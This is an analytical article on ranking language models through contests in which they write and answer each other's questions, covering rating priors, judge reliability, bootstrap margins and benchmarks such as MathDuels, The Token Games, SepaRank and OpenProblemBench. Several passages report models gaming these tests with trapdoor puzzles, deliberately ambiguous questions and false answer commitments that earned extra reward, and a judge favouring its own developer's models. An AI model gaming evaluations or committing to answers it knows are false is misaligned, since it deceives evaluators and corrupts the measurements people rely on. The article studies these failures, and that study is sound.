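*Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons* (2022) argues for the logistic prior. Using no prior treats every rating from minus to plus infinity as equally plausible, which puts nearly all the weight on extreme values. The logistic prior instead treats every chance of beating an average opponent, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one win and one loss against such an opponent, so 100 wins and no losses give odds of 101 to 1. The paper warns that the result also depends on whether the program searches over the rating or its exponential. Searching over the exponential gives odds of 50 to 1 for the same record, a lead of only 680 points.

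The four strongest models in the trial came close to this situation, with at most 29 losses between them in 908 episodes. If all questions were equally hard, a model with five losses in 227 episodes would be rated about 40 points below one with four. The width of the answerers' prior also reflects how far apart the eight models are. Removing GPT-3.5, which is at the bottom of the table, would probably narrow the prior and lower the top ratings, even though the top models' records against the other authors would barely change.

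### An easy question or a missed error

The rating model takes each outcome as given, but an answer can survive because it is right or because the critic missed what was wrong with it. Suppose again that nobody faults a right answer. If 80% of the answers to a question survive, it could be that 80% are correct and the critic catches every error, that 60% are correct and it catches half of the errors, or that 20% are correct and it catches a quarter of them. Running more episodes would give a more precise estimate of the survival rate, but it wouldn't show which case is real.

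Marro and colleagues considered giving each model three ratings, for writing questions, answering them and finding errors. They gave up the idea because a win or loss doesn't show which rating should change. If an answer survives because the question was easy, the model that wrote the question should lose points for writing questions. If the answer survives because that model missed an error, the model should lose points only for finding errors. A win for the model is just as ambiguous, since the question may have been hard or the model unusually good at finding errors.

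Marro and colleagues therefore combine writing and criticism into one author strength. An author that writes very hard questions but misses half the errors can have the same strength as one that writes textbook exercises and catches every error. Author strength measures how often other models lose to the author, and it reflects the difficulty of the author's questions only if all authors are equally good critics. Marro and colleagues warn against reading it as a general capability.

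Missed errors also distort the answerers' ratings. Suppose a strong model is right 95% of the time and a weak one 20%. With a perfect critic, their ratings are 4.3 log-odds units apart. If the critic misses half of the errors, 97.5% of the strong model's answers and 60% of the weak model's pass, and the gap shrinks to 3.3 units, a drop of about 190 Elo points. The order stays the same here, but it could change if the critic missed more of one model's errors than another's.

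A second critic would help separate the two explanations. Suppose two critics read the same 1,000 answers. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 50, including 20 that the first also found. The first critic found 20 of the second's 50, which suggests that it catches about 40% of errors. There would then be about 100 errors in all, 30 of which neither critic found. If the critics tend to miss the same errors, the true number is higher. Marro and colleagues note that disagreements between critics provide this kind of information, but leave a rating model that uses it to future work.

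### What unreliable verdicts can still establish

*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows when models can be ranked correctly even though the judge's error rates are unknown. Suppose a judge marks answers right or wrong, and accepts 60% of one model's answers and 50% of another's. If the judge is perfect, these are the models' true scores. If it accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the true scores are 40% and 20%. The first model is ahead in both cases. As long as the judge has the same error rates for every model and accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, we can recover the ranking but not the true scores.

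With three or more grades, even the models' ranking can be impossible to recover. Suppose a judge gives model A the marks 1, 2 and 3 on 10%, 80% and 10% of its answers, and gives model B the same marks on 40%, 20% and 40%. Both average 2. If the judge wrongly marks 30% of the answers that deserve a 3 down to a 2, B is better, with a true average of 2.17 to A's 2.04. If it instead wrongly marks 30% of the answers that deserve a 1 up to a 2, A is better, with a true average of 1.96 to B's 1.83. Both errors are consistent with the same marks, so further grading by this judge can't show which model is better.

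This is a reason for the protocol to refuse partial credit, even though this is harsh on an answer with one false remark. But the condition about equal error rates is hard to meet. A critic probably misses more of a strong model's errors, since they tend to be subtler, and this would inflate the strong model's rating.

### Questions that drop out

The fit uses only questions that passed the screening and episodes that ended with a winner. A question drops out when its author's solution is wrong, which is more likely when the question is hard. This may bias the ratings, whereas random dropout would only make them less precise.

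Suppose an author writes 22 questions of difficulty −2 and 22 of difficulty 2, an average of 0. It solves all the easy ones and two of the hard ones. Only those 24 pass the screening, and their average difficulty is −1.67, so the author's strength is rated about 290 Elo points below the average of everything it wrote. This lower figure is correct by Marro and colleagues' definition, which makes author strength conditional on passing the screening. But it makes authors harder to compare, because GPT-5.2 has a question in all 44 fields and GPT-3.5 in only eight. Allowing five attempts per field increases the selection, because an author that fails with a hard question can try again with an easier one.

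Answerers all face nearly the same surviving questions, so this selection affects their ranking less. Dropping episodes that have no winner could matter more. Suppose a strong model gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and the adjudicators cannot settle disputes over five of the wrong ones. Dropping those five halves the model's losses and raises its rating by about 120 points. This didn't happen in the trial, where all 1,897 episodes had a winner, but unsettled disputes should become more common as questions get harder.

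### Rating the judges as well

In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, every verdict counts equally, whichever judge gave it. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a reliability factor γ for each judge. When a judge compares answers from models i and j, whose scores are sᵢ and sⱼ, the chance that it prefers i's answer is

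1 / (1 + exp(−γ(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

A judge with a large γ nearly always prefers the better model, even when the gap is small. As γ approaches zero, the judge's choices become random. In one panel of eight judges, the estimates of γ ranged from 0.046 to 3.51. If two models' scores were one unit apart, the least reliable of these judges would prefer the better model 51% of the time and the most reliable 97%. A program estimates the scores and the reliabilities together, so verdicts from unreliable judges have little influence on the ranking.

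Doubling every score and halving every γ would leave the probabilities unchanged, so Xu and colleagues fix the scale by making the γs multiply to 1. Their proof also requires at least two judges, models that are not all equally good, and a chance for every judge to compare every pair of models. The last condition matters in practice. In a test with 45 models and a fixed number of comparisons, comparing just enough pairs to link all the models produced a ranking that correlated at 0.61 with the full ranking, where 1 means the same order. Doubling the number of pairs raised the correlation to 0.82.

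In simulations, rankings that ignored the differences between judges became, in the paper's phrase, "more confidently wrong" as data accumulated, because the error margins shrank around biased scores. On real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the weighted ranking correlated at 0.996 with one based on human votes, compared with 0.970 for the unweighted ranking. Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which Xu and colleagues count in the method's favour. But GPT-4's lead over Claude-v1 was 0.003 units, far less than the margin of error.

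The main weakness is that γ measures how well a judge agrees with the fitted ranking, not whether the judge is right. If six of eight judges prefer long answers, the fitted scores will partly reflect length, and a judge that ignores length will seem unreliable. The method assumes that judges' errors are independent once the scores and reliabilities are known, and Xu and colleagues leave shared biases to later work.

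The framework would not solve the refutation trial's problem of missed errors either. It can compare judges because several of them assess the same models and reach different verdicts, but in the trial, only the author read the answers it accepted.

### Resampling questions

A rating needs a margin of error, usually computed with the bootstrap. The analyst builds a new data set by drawing items at random from the old one, putting each item back after drawing it, so some items appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then recomputes the ratings and repeats the procedure many times. The range containing the middle 95% of a rating's recomputed values is its margin of error.

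Marro and colleagues draw whole questions with replacement. Each new data set has 271 questions, with all seven answers to each, and leaves out about 37% of the originals. Drawing single answers would be wrong because answers to the same question are not independent: if a question is unusually hard, all seven models are more likely to fail it. GPT-3.5's author strength, for example, is estimated from 56 answers to only eight questions. If the correlation between answers to the same question were 0.5, those 56 answers would carry about as much information as 56/(1 + 6 × 0.5) = 14 independent ones. Drawing whole questions also keeps comparisons between answerers fair, because a hard question that appears twice counts twice for every model that answered it.

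The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from having these questions rather than others like them. Every new data set contains the same missed errors and lacks the same dropped questions, and Marro and colleagues keep the widths of the priors fixed throughout. A model with a perfect record also has one in every new data set, so its margin of error can look small even though the prior determines how far ahead it is.

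## Tests in which models write the questions for each other

In early 1535 two masters of arithmetic in Venice, Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia, set each other thirty problems. On 22 February they left both lists with a notary and agreed to hand over their solutions forty or fifty days later. According to History News Network, the loser would owe a lavish tavern dinner for each unsolved problem, but the main stakes were honor and reputation.

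Fior's teacher, Scipione dal Ferro, had discovered a rule for solving equations of the form x³ + px = q and never published it. Fior knew this secret rule, and all thirty of his problems needed it, although they looked quite different. In one of those translated in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, a man sells a sapphire for 500 ducats and makes a profit equal to the cube root of what he paid. If x is the profit, then x³ + x = 500. In another, a tree 12 braccia high breaks so that the height of the stump is the cube root of the length of the part that came off. If x is the height of the stump, then x³ + x = 12.

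Tartaglia found the rule for himself on 12 February, according to MacTutor's *Niccoló Tartaglia and how to solve Cubic Equations*. He said he then solved all thirty of Fior's problems in two hours. Tartaglia's own problems were each of a different kind, and Fior solved none of them.

The contest didn't need a referee who knew more mathematics than the contestants, because anyone can check a solution by putting it back into the equation. But all thirty of Fior's problems depended on the same rule. If Tartaglia had not found it in time, he would probably have solved none of them, and the contest would have been a draw at zero. That score would not have shown that Tartaglia could write many kinds of problem that Fior couldn't solve, while Fior could write only one kind that Tartaglia couldn't.

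### What an author gains, and how it can cheat

Several benchmarks from 2026 revive this format with language models. A model earns credit for answering the others' questions and for writing questions that the others fail. Newly written questions are less likely to be in the models' training data, and stronger models can write harder ones, so the test has no fixed maximum score. It also measures the ability to write questions, which ordinary benchmarks don't. But there are easier ways to make other models fail than writing a good problem.

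A model can write a question such as "What number am I thinking of?" The model that wrote it has the answer, but skill won't help other models find it.

A trapdoor question is harder to rule out. Multiplying 101 by 103 to get 10,403 is easy, but finding the two factors of 10,403 takes longer, and with primes as large as those used in RSA encryption it is practically impossible. A question asking for the factors would pass the question screening in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking because it is clear and its answer is easy to check. But the model that wrote it could not answer it either without a record of the primes it multiplied.

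An author can also exploit ambiguity by leaving a convention unstated, which lets it find fault with either answer. For example, it could ask whether −2^2^3 equals −256. By the usual convention the top power comes first, so the expression means −(2⁸) and the answer is yes. Working from left to right instead gives (−2)² = 4 and then 4³ = 64, so the answer is no.

To prevent this, a protocol can make the author commit to an answer in advance. But the author may commit to a wrong answer, by mistake or on purpose, and the models that answer correctly then lose. The remedy depends on who judges the committed answer. The Token Games uses a program to judge it, MathDuels uses another model, and SepaRank doesn't judge it at all.

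### Puzzles that a program can check

In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) had 18 models play 918 duels of 14 rounds each. Each puzzle is a short Python function, and the task is to find an input for which it returns "true". The model that writes the puzzle must also supply such an input, and it loses the round if that input doesn't work when a program runs it. This happened in 28% of rounds.

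This rule penalizes false commitments and removes most of the ambiguity, because Python's behavior determines what the code means. Grok 4.20, for example, wrote a question that required a number x that equals zero and makes 1/x negative. Its own answer was −0.0, which works under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, but Python stops with an error on division by zero, so Grok lost the round.

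Trapdoors are still possible. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which finished first and second, relied heavily on them. About half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved cryptography, and nearly half of GPT-5.4's involved hashing, which scrambles an input in a way that is very hard to reverse.

Henniger and Poesia had each model try its own puzzles again without its notes. GPT-5.4 had won 431 rounds with puzzles its opponents couldn't solve, and it failed on 99 of those itself. Henniger and Poesia think the few puzzles of this kind across all models are probably just difficult, because each has a working input, but trapdoor puzzles have one too. One failed attempt doesn't prove that a puzzle is a trapdoor, but up to 23% of GPT-5.4's wins as an author may reflect the information it had when writing the puzzles rather than its reasoning ability.

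### A model that decides when answers disagree

Most mathematics problems don't come with a program that can check the answer. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a contest that uses the problem writer's own answer as a provisional answer key. Fifteen models took part, four of them at both high and low reasoning effort, for a total of 19 entrants. Each entrant wrote 30 problems, five in each of six areas of mathematics, and tried to solve everyone else's.

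Writing a problem takes three stages. The author receives a topic and writes a prompt that asks for a hard problem on it. It then follows its own prompt and produces a problem and an answer, which must be a single expression such as a number. Finally, it revises the problem in one or more rounds to make it harder.

Xu and colleagues tested the stages separately with four of the models that were strongest at writing problems. When these models wrote their problems in one step, 5% of answers were wrong. Writing a prompt first raised this to 9.5%, and the full procedure raised it to 25%. Letting the answering models run code lowered the 25% only to 21%, so most of the added difficulty did not come from long calculations.

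The hardest problems often look simple. GPT-5.2 wrote a question about the homotopy groups of an elaborate topological space. The question takes graduate training even to read, but 17 of the 19 entrants got it right. Only 11 got the right answer when GPT-5.2 asked how many ways there are to color the corners of a regular 12-sided polygon under a few simple restrictions. A reader can almost tell from the wording of the topology question which theory to use, but has to find a method for the coloring question.

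A program compares each answer with the author's. If they all match, the author's answer becomes the official answer. If any differs, GPT-5.4 acts as verifier and receives the problem, the author's answer, and the other answers with their reasoning. It decides whether the problem has exactly one solution and which of the submitted answers is right, and its choice becomes the official answer.

In one case, Kimi K2.5 wrote a problem about counting the subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 that contain no two numbers differing by 1, 2, 10 or 11. It committed to 199 as the answer. If the numbers are hours on a clock, the chosen hours must be at least three apart. You can choose no hours in one way, one hour in 12 ways, two in 42, three in 40 and four in 3, which makes 98 subsets. Sixteen entrants answered 98, and it replaced 199 as the answer to the problem. An author that gets its own problem wrong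 keeps some credit for it, but no more than it gets for the average problem it answered correctly.

The verifier in MathDuels excluded only 11 of the 570 problems. Marro and colleagues' screening removed nearly a quarter of the questions, though several of the models that wrote them were much weaker than those in MathDuels, and every model could object to a question. So either the models in MathDuels wrote unusually few flawed problems or the verifier missed some.

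GPT-5.4 was also a contestant, and the best answerer. When its answer differed from an author's, it had to judge its own work. To see whether the choice of verifier mattered, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro repeat the verification of 414 problems. The two verifiers chose different answers to only two problems, and each was wrong once. They disagreed on whether to exclude ten problems, nearly as many as GPT-5.4 excluded in the whole contest. Their 97.5% agreement on exclusions is only slightly above the 96% expected if each had excluded 2% of problems at random.

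### The best answerer and the best author

Each entrant received one rating for answering problems and another for writing them, both based on the Rasch model. The writing rating is the average difficulty of an entrant's problems. The combined rating is the average of the two. The table shows six of the 19 entrants.

| Entrant (reasoning effort) | Answering | Writing | Combined | Plausible ranks |
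|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2,214 | 1,624 | 1,919 | 1–2 |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 2,268 | 1,473 | 1,870 | 1–3 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 2,047 | 1,427 | 1,737 | 2–6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 2,043 | 1,307 | 1,675 | 3–8 |
| Grok 4.20 (high) | 1,950 | 1,020 | 1,485 | 7–14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (low) | 1,264 | 1,226 | 1,245 | 16–19 |

GPT-5.4 was the best at answering problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because it wrote harder ones. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh at answering and last at writing, while Gemini 3 Flash at low effort ranked last at answering and eighth at writing. The two abilities are evidently different, and no principle determines how much each should count. If answering counted for more than about 74% of the combined rating, GPT-5.4 would be first.

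The plausible ranks come from a bootstrap. An entrant's best and worst plausible ranks are five places apart on average, so a typical entrant could belong in any of six positions out of 19. One reason the ranges are this wide is that 39% of the valid problems, about 218, were solved by every answerer and so didn't help rank them.

Xu and colleagues also argue that the contest gets harder as stronger models join. They report that at least one of the three best earlier models failed on 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest entrants, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, compared with 8.0% of the problems written by other models. But the paper counts 275 problems by the two new models, which could have written only 60 between them at 30 each. The percentages would fit 16 of 58 problems by the new models and 40 of 501 by the others, and those totals add up to the 559 valid problems. If those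 counts are right, the new models' rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 40%, and the conclusion would hold. However, 76 of 275 is also 27.6%, so the percentages alone don't show which count is right.

### Mistakes that every model shares

The MathDuels verifier examines a problem only if at least one answer differs from the author's. If all 18 answerers had matched Kimi's wrong count of 199 solutions to the clock problem, it would have become the official answer without any check. Any of the 218 problems on which all the answers matched could have a wrong official answer for the same reason.

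Such an error hardly affects the current ranking. Every answerer gets the mark, and the author loses credit because its problem looks easy. The error does more harm when a better model joins and answers 98. That answer triggers the first check, and the verifier, GPT-5.4, has to decide between the newcomer and all the earlier models. GPT-5.4 itself answered 199, so it may well repeat its mistake and deny the most capable model in the contest a mark for a correct answer.

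Nobody knows how common these errors are. When 19 entrants derive the same unusual number, it is usually correct, because careless mistakes tend to produce different numbers. But a tempting wrong method can lead them all to the same wrong number. If people checked 50 of the 218 unanimous answers at random and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% were wrong.

### Forecasting the author's answer

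SepaRank, which a group of eight researchers proposed in July 2026, does without a verifier. The author writes a question with two possible answers, labelled 1 and 0, and secretly commits to one. Each answerer states the probability p that the committed answer is 1. It then receives a penalty called a Brier score:

penalty = (p − committed answer)².

If the author committed to 1, a forecast of 0.8 costs 0.2² = 0.04, and a forecast of 0.2 costs 0.8² = 0.64. A forecast of 0.5 costs 0.25 either way. The rule rewards honest forecasts. If an answerer believes that the chance of a 1 is q, its expected penalty is

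q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p = q.

The question's author scores the variance of the answerers' forecasts, so its score is highest when the forecasts differ most. If five answerers forecast 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is (0.16 + 0.09 + 0 + 0.09 + 0.16)/5 = 0.10. If all five forecast the same number, the author scores zero. A program puts each model's author and answerer results on a common scale and averages them to get the model's final score.

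This protects against questions that rely on the author's private information. Sensible answerers who are asked whether the author is thinking of an even number will all say 0.5, so the question earns nothing. The same applies to a trapdoor question that no answerer can solve. The protection weakens when some answerers are overconfident, because an author can then gain by asking something that nobody can know. GPT-4o mini was on the wrong side 40% of the time but stayed confident, and its average penalty was 0.388, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5.

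An author can also enlarge a small difference between answerers by joining many questions into one. Suppose one answerer is 99% sure of each of 50 independent statements and another is 95% sure. If the author asks whether all 50 are true, the answerers' forecasts should be 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61 and 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.08. The designers acknowledge this but suggest it may be a fair way to make a question harder, since answering 50 parts correctly takes more knowledge or care than answering one.

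The designers tried SepaRank on 11 models from five developers. They ran ten games of 20 rounds for each of two versions. In one version, models wrote questions in plain language, and in the other they wrote small programs and committed to the output. Five models answered each question. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o mini came last. The program version clearly separated GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and third-placed Qwen 3.7-Max, while many models ranked next to each other in the plain-language version were statistically indistinguishable. To save money, the designers ran all the models with little or no reasoning. This probably hurt the results of Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did better in a later test with reasoning turned on.

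### When a question need not have a true answer

In the program version, a computer can run each program and compare its output with the committed answer. The two matched for 87% of the questions. The other 13%, whether the committed answers were lies or mistakes, earned their authors 2.4 times as much reward on average, or about 26% of the authors' total. GPT-5.5 had the highest score and was the least honest author. It reused the same kind of question, alternating between true and false commitments.

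A false commitment can raise an author's score. An author that asks whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and commits to "yes" scores nothing, because every answerer forecasts 1. One author in the trial asked this and committed to "no". If three answerers trust such an author and forecast 1, while two suspect a trick and forecast 0.5, the variance is 0.06. Differences in trust, rather than in arithmetic ability, produce that variance. After this author's false commitment, Qwen 3.7-Max started to forecast 0.5 to limit its losses. If every answerer did the same, neither false commitments nor honest questions would raise an author's score.

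Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than the designers expected, mainly as an author. Its commitments were true 97.5% of the time, and 92% of its programs contained comments, many of which explained the computation that other models were supposed to find hard. A ranking that places such a model lower partly measures how readily models mislead.

Some questions had no true answer. A model playing under the name Erin asked whether exactly one of two statements is true: that 2 + 2 = 5, or that Erin committed to 0 on this question. The first statement is false, so the answer depends on the second. If Erin commits to 0, meaning "no", the second statement is true and the answer is "yes". If Erin commits to 1, the second statement is false and the answer is "no". Either commitment is therefore wrong, but SepaRank can score the question like any other because the answerers only have to predict which one Erin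 chose.

They often made these predictions from an author's record. One model repeatedly asked whether the current year was 2025 and always committed to "yes". It once asked about 2026 and committed to "yes" again. Kimi K2.7 used this pattern to forecast "yes" with certainty, whatever the date. Predicting what another player will do is a skill that probably goes along with general ability, but a model can excel at it without being able to tell whether a proof is correct. SepaRank can therefore rank models, but it can't establish that any particular answer is right.

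The organizers could void false commitments in the program version with almost no extra work, because they already run the programs. In the plain-language version, someone would first have to decide which commitments are false, and SepaRank was designed so that no one has to make that judgment.

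## Whether the rankings are stable and what they measure

The trial by Marro and colleagues ranked eight models. Before relying on the ranking, one would want to know whether other questions or other judges would have produced the same order, and whether the order reflects mathematical ability. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, if all judges share a bias, the order could stay the same with different questions or judges and still not reflect mathematical ability.

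### Comparing two rankings

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. Kendall's τ (tau) looks at every pair of models. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Eight models make 28 pairs. If two rankings disagree only about one pair of neighbours, τ is (27 − 1)/28, or 0.93. Spearman's ρ (rho) uses the distance d between a model's positions in the two rankings. For n models,

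ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of eight moves each by one place, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/504, or 0.98. Both ρ and Kendall's τ are 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. τ is easier to interpret, because the share of pairs that the two rankings order differently is (1 − τ)/2.

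### Two groups of models

Marro and colleagues compared their answerer ratings with the same models' scores on three 2025 contests that have answer keys: the AIME, the Brown University Math Olympiad (BRUMO) and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The table gives the results with 95% ranges. The last column shows how well sorting the models by release date, newest first, would have done.

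| Contest | Trial's ratings, ρ | Trial's ratings, τ | Release date, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.85 (0.74 to 0.95) | 0.71 (0.50 to 0.86) | 0.86 |
| BRUMO | 0.83 (0.69 to 0.95) | 0.67 (0.43 to 0.86) | 0.76 |
| HMMT | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.93) | 0.66 (0.47 to 0.84) | 0.93 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the eight models fall into two groups of very different ability. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale scored between 82% and 98% on the contests, while the other four scored between 1% and 28%. Almost any mathematics test would rank the first four above the others.

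Suppose a test only separated the two groups and ordered the models at random within each. Of the 28 pairs, 16 contain one model from each group and would always be ordered correctly. Agreements and disagreements among the other 12 cancel on average, so τ averages 16/28, or 0.57. Ordering four models at random gives an average sum of squared distances of 10. The two groups together give 20, so ρ averages 1 − 120/504, or 0.76. Both values lie inside every range in the table. On the AIME, where GPT-3.5 came last, a test that also always put GPT-3.5 last would average 0.83 for ρ and 0.68 for τ, close to the trial's results.

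Release date does about as well as the trial because it also separates the groups. The trial's figures are probably slightly low because they are averages over resampled sets of questions. The strong four were all released within a month of each other in late 2025, so their order of release is weak evidence of their relative ability. The contests can't settle the order of the strong four either. Their AIME scores range from 89% to 96%, each with a margin of error of 4 to 6 points. The only clear gap is on HMMT, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% and the other three scored at least 97%.

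Author strength correlates even less with the answerer ratings (ρ = 0.69, τ = 0.47). Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that writing questions and answering them are distinct abilities. For instance, Llama 4 Maverick ranked notably higher as an answerer than as an author, while GPT-4o did the opposite.

### Predicting results on new questions

Marro and colleagues tested whether the ratings carry over to other questions. They fitted the ratings on four-fifths of the questions, predicted who would win on the rest, and repeated this until every question had been held out. The predictions were right 92.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for always predicting that the answerer wins.

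The ratings clearly carry over, but this is little evidence of the order within each group. Judging from the trial's totals, a rule that strong answerers always win and weak ones always lose would be right about 80% of the time. If the rule also predicted that weak answerers beat weak authors, it could be right up to 95% of the time. The strong four won about 97% of the episodes in which they were the answerer, so a better ordering of them could improve the predictions by almost nothing.

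A smaller experiment offers better evidence about the order within the groups. Marro and colleagues repeated part of the trial with two variants of the instructions, one without the guidelines for writing good questions and one without the warning to question writers that someone would check their solutions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions, seven models answered, and GPT-5.4 was the only judge. The average ρ between the three rankings was 0.93. Leaving out the guidelines didn't change the order, and leaving out the warning moved one model past two others.

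If the order within the groups were random, two rankings of three strong and four weak models would have a 1 in 144 chance of matching exactly, so the order was probably not just luck. But GPT-5.4 judged all three versions, and if it grades some models' answers more leniently than others', that leniency would affect the ranking in every version.

### Replacing the human adjudicators

Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn and recomputed the ratings. The new rankings correlated with the original at 0.98 or higher, even when GPT-3.5 was the adjudicator. They conclude that models can reliably settle disputes about the work of much stronger ones, and that people may be able to do the same when models surpass them.

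The test could hardly have come out differently, because people had decided only 44 disputes in a trial of 1,897 episodes, and the models replaced them only in those. The other 98% of the outcomes stayed the same. Deciding the 44 disputes by coin toss would have changed about 22 outcomes, just over 1% of the total.

GPT-3.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 left the order of the answerers unchanged. Each of the other five swapped one pair of adjacent answerers, so at least two answerers were so close that a handful of disputes decided which ranked higher. A more demanding test would give a weak model all 620 or so disputes about answers, including those the panel settled unanimously, and compare its verdicts with people's.

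### Eighty-two open problems and four judges

Marro and colleagues' questions were too easy for the best models. In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead used 82 problems that, as far as they could find, nobody had solved. Forty-six are in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. The oldest, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, dates from 1742, and the newest from 2025.

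Seven models each submitted one solution per problem. They had up to 12 hours and could run code but not search the web. Four of the models also served as judges and had no reference solutions. A judge had to list what the problem required, check the decisive steps and take the argument as written, without filling in missing lemmas. The judge then rated the problem as solved, partly solved or unsolved, and rated partial progress as trivial, nontrivial or a breakthrough. The 574 solutions received 2,296 reviews.

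One problem concerns the residual entropy of a network, which depends on the number of ways to turn its links into arrows so that every node has as many arrows coming in as going out. Linus Pauling proposed an estimate of this entropy, and the question is whether its error vanishes as the number of links per node grows, however many nodes there are. Qwen3.8-Max proved that it does, but only for networks that are not too large relative to the number of links per node. Kimi K3 reduced the problem for a special family of networks to an estimate that it couldn't prove. GPT-6 Astra found a bound on the error that doesn't depend on the number of nodes, and all four judges accepted its solution.

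The table shows how many of each model's 82 solutions each judge accepted as complete.

| Solver | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge: Kimi K3 | Judge: GLM-5.3 | Judge: Qwen3.8-Max | Average solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 (18.3%) | 13 (15.9%) | 9 (11.0%) | 9 (11.0%) | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 (8.5%) | 6 (7.3%) | 5 (6.1%) | 5 (6.1%) | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 (2.4%) | 7 (8.5%) | 7 (8.5%) | 6 (7.3%) | 6.7% |
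| Kimi K3 | 3 (3.7%) | 7 (8.5%) | 5 (6.1%) | 5 (6.1%) | 6.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 (1.2%) | 6 (7.3%) | 6 (7.3%) | 5 (6.1%) | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 (1.2%) | 4 (4.9%) | 3 (3.7%) | 4 (4.9%) | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 (1.2%) | 2 (2.4%) | 3 (3.7%) | 2 (2.4%) | 2.4% |

Astra leads under every judge, but the order below it changes. Qwen3.8-Max is second or joint second under three judges and fourth under GPT-5.6 Sol. The rankings by Kimi, GLM and Qwen agree more with one another (tie-adjusted τ of 0.79 to 0.92) than with the ranking by GPT-5.6 Sol (0.49 to 0.65).

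Most of the differences below first place are smaller than the sampling error. A model with 5 accepted solutions has a solve rate of 6.1%, and the standard error is

√(0.061 × 0.939 / 82) = 0.026,

or 2.6 percentage points. Its underlying rate could easily be 3% or 9%, so nobody can rank models with 5, 6 and 7 accepted solutions.

Even Astra's lead is uncertain under some of the judges. With GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, the lead is large, at 15 to 7. With GLM or Qwen, Astra is only two or three problems ahead of the runner-up, which would not be statistically significant even if Astra had solved every problem the runner-up did. All four judges read the same solutions, so a lucky run by Astra could raise its score under every judge, and their results are not four independent confirmations of its lead.

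Results can change a good deal from one run to the next. When Li and colleagues reran Qwen3.8-Max with different agent software, GLM accepted 5 solutions instead of 7, with one problem newly solved and three lost. When they then gave the model web access, the total stayed at 5, but three problems were newly solved and three were lost. With 5 solutions, Qwen would have fallen from second place to joint third in GLM's ranking.

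The solve-rate rankings are also based on few problems. Depending on the judge, the seven models together solved only 13 to 16 of the 82 problems, and problems that no model solved can't help rank them. In mathematics, Qwen accepted only one solution, which was Astra's.

### Whether judges favour their own models

GPT-5.6 Sol gave 22 of its 30 "solved" verdicts, or 73%, to the two OpenAI models. For the other judges, the share was between 37% and 42%. Strictness alone can't explain this, because GPT-5.6 Sol accepted more solutions from OpenAI's models than any other judge did, and far fewer from other developers' models.

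This pattern looks like favouritism, but a better judge could also produce it by recognising correct solutions that the others failed to follow and noticing errors that they missed. Only experts who read the disputed solutions could tell which explanation is right. The three other judges show no clear preference for their own solutions. Without the verdicts that models gave on their own solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max tie for second place.

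A preference of this kind wouldn't always favour the judge's own developer. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers that users had already voted on. Compared with the voters, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own developers. Claude Haiku 4.5 was harder on Anthropic's systems than the voters were, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's. Stopping judges from assessing their own family would therefore remove only some of the bias.

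### How often judges agree on the same solution

The four judges in OpenProblemBench unanimously accepted 8 of Astra's solutions, unanimously rejected 67, and split on the other 7. They agreed on 91% of the solutions, but most of that agreement was on rejections. Of the 15 solutions that at least one judge accepted, all four accepted only 8. Astra's solve rate is 9.8% if a solution needs every judge's approval and 18.3% if one judge is enough.

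The judges agreed much less about partial progress. When ranked by the number of solutions that were complete or made more than trivial progress, GLM-5.3-Flash comes second with GPT-5.6 Sol as judge (75 of 82) and sixth with Qwen as judge (38 of 82). The judges also noted whether a solution claimed more than it proved. Depending on the judge, 25, 60, 62 or 76 of GLM-5.3-Flash's solutions did. The highest count came from GLM-5.3 as judge, which is the larger model in the same family.

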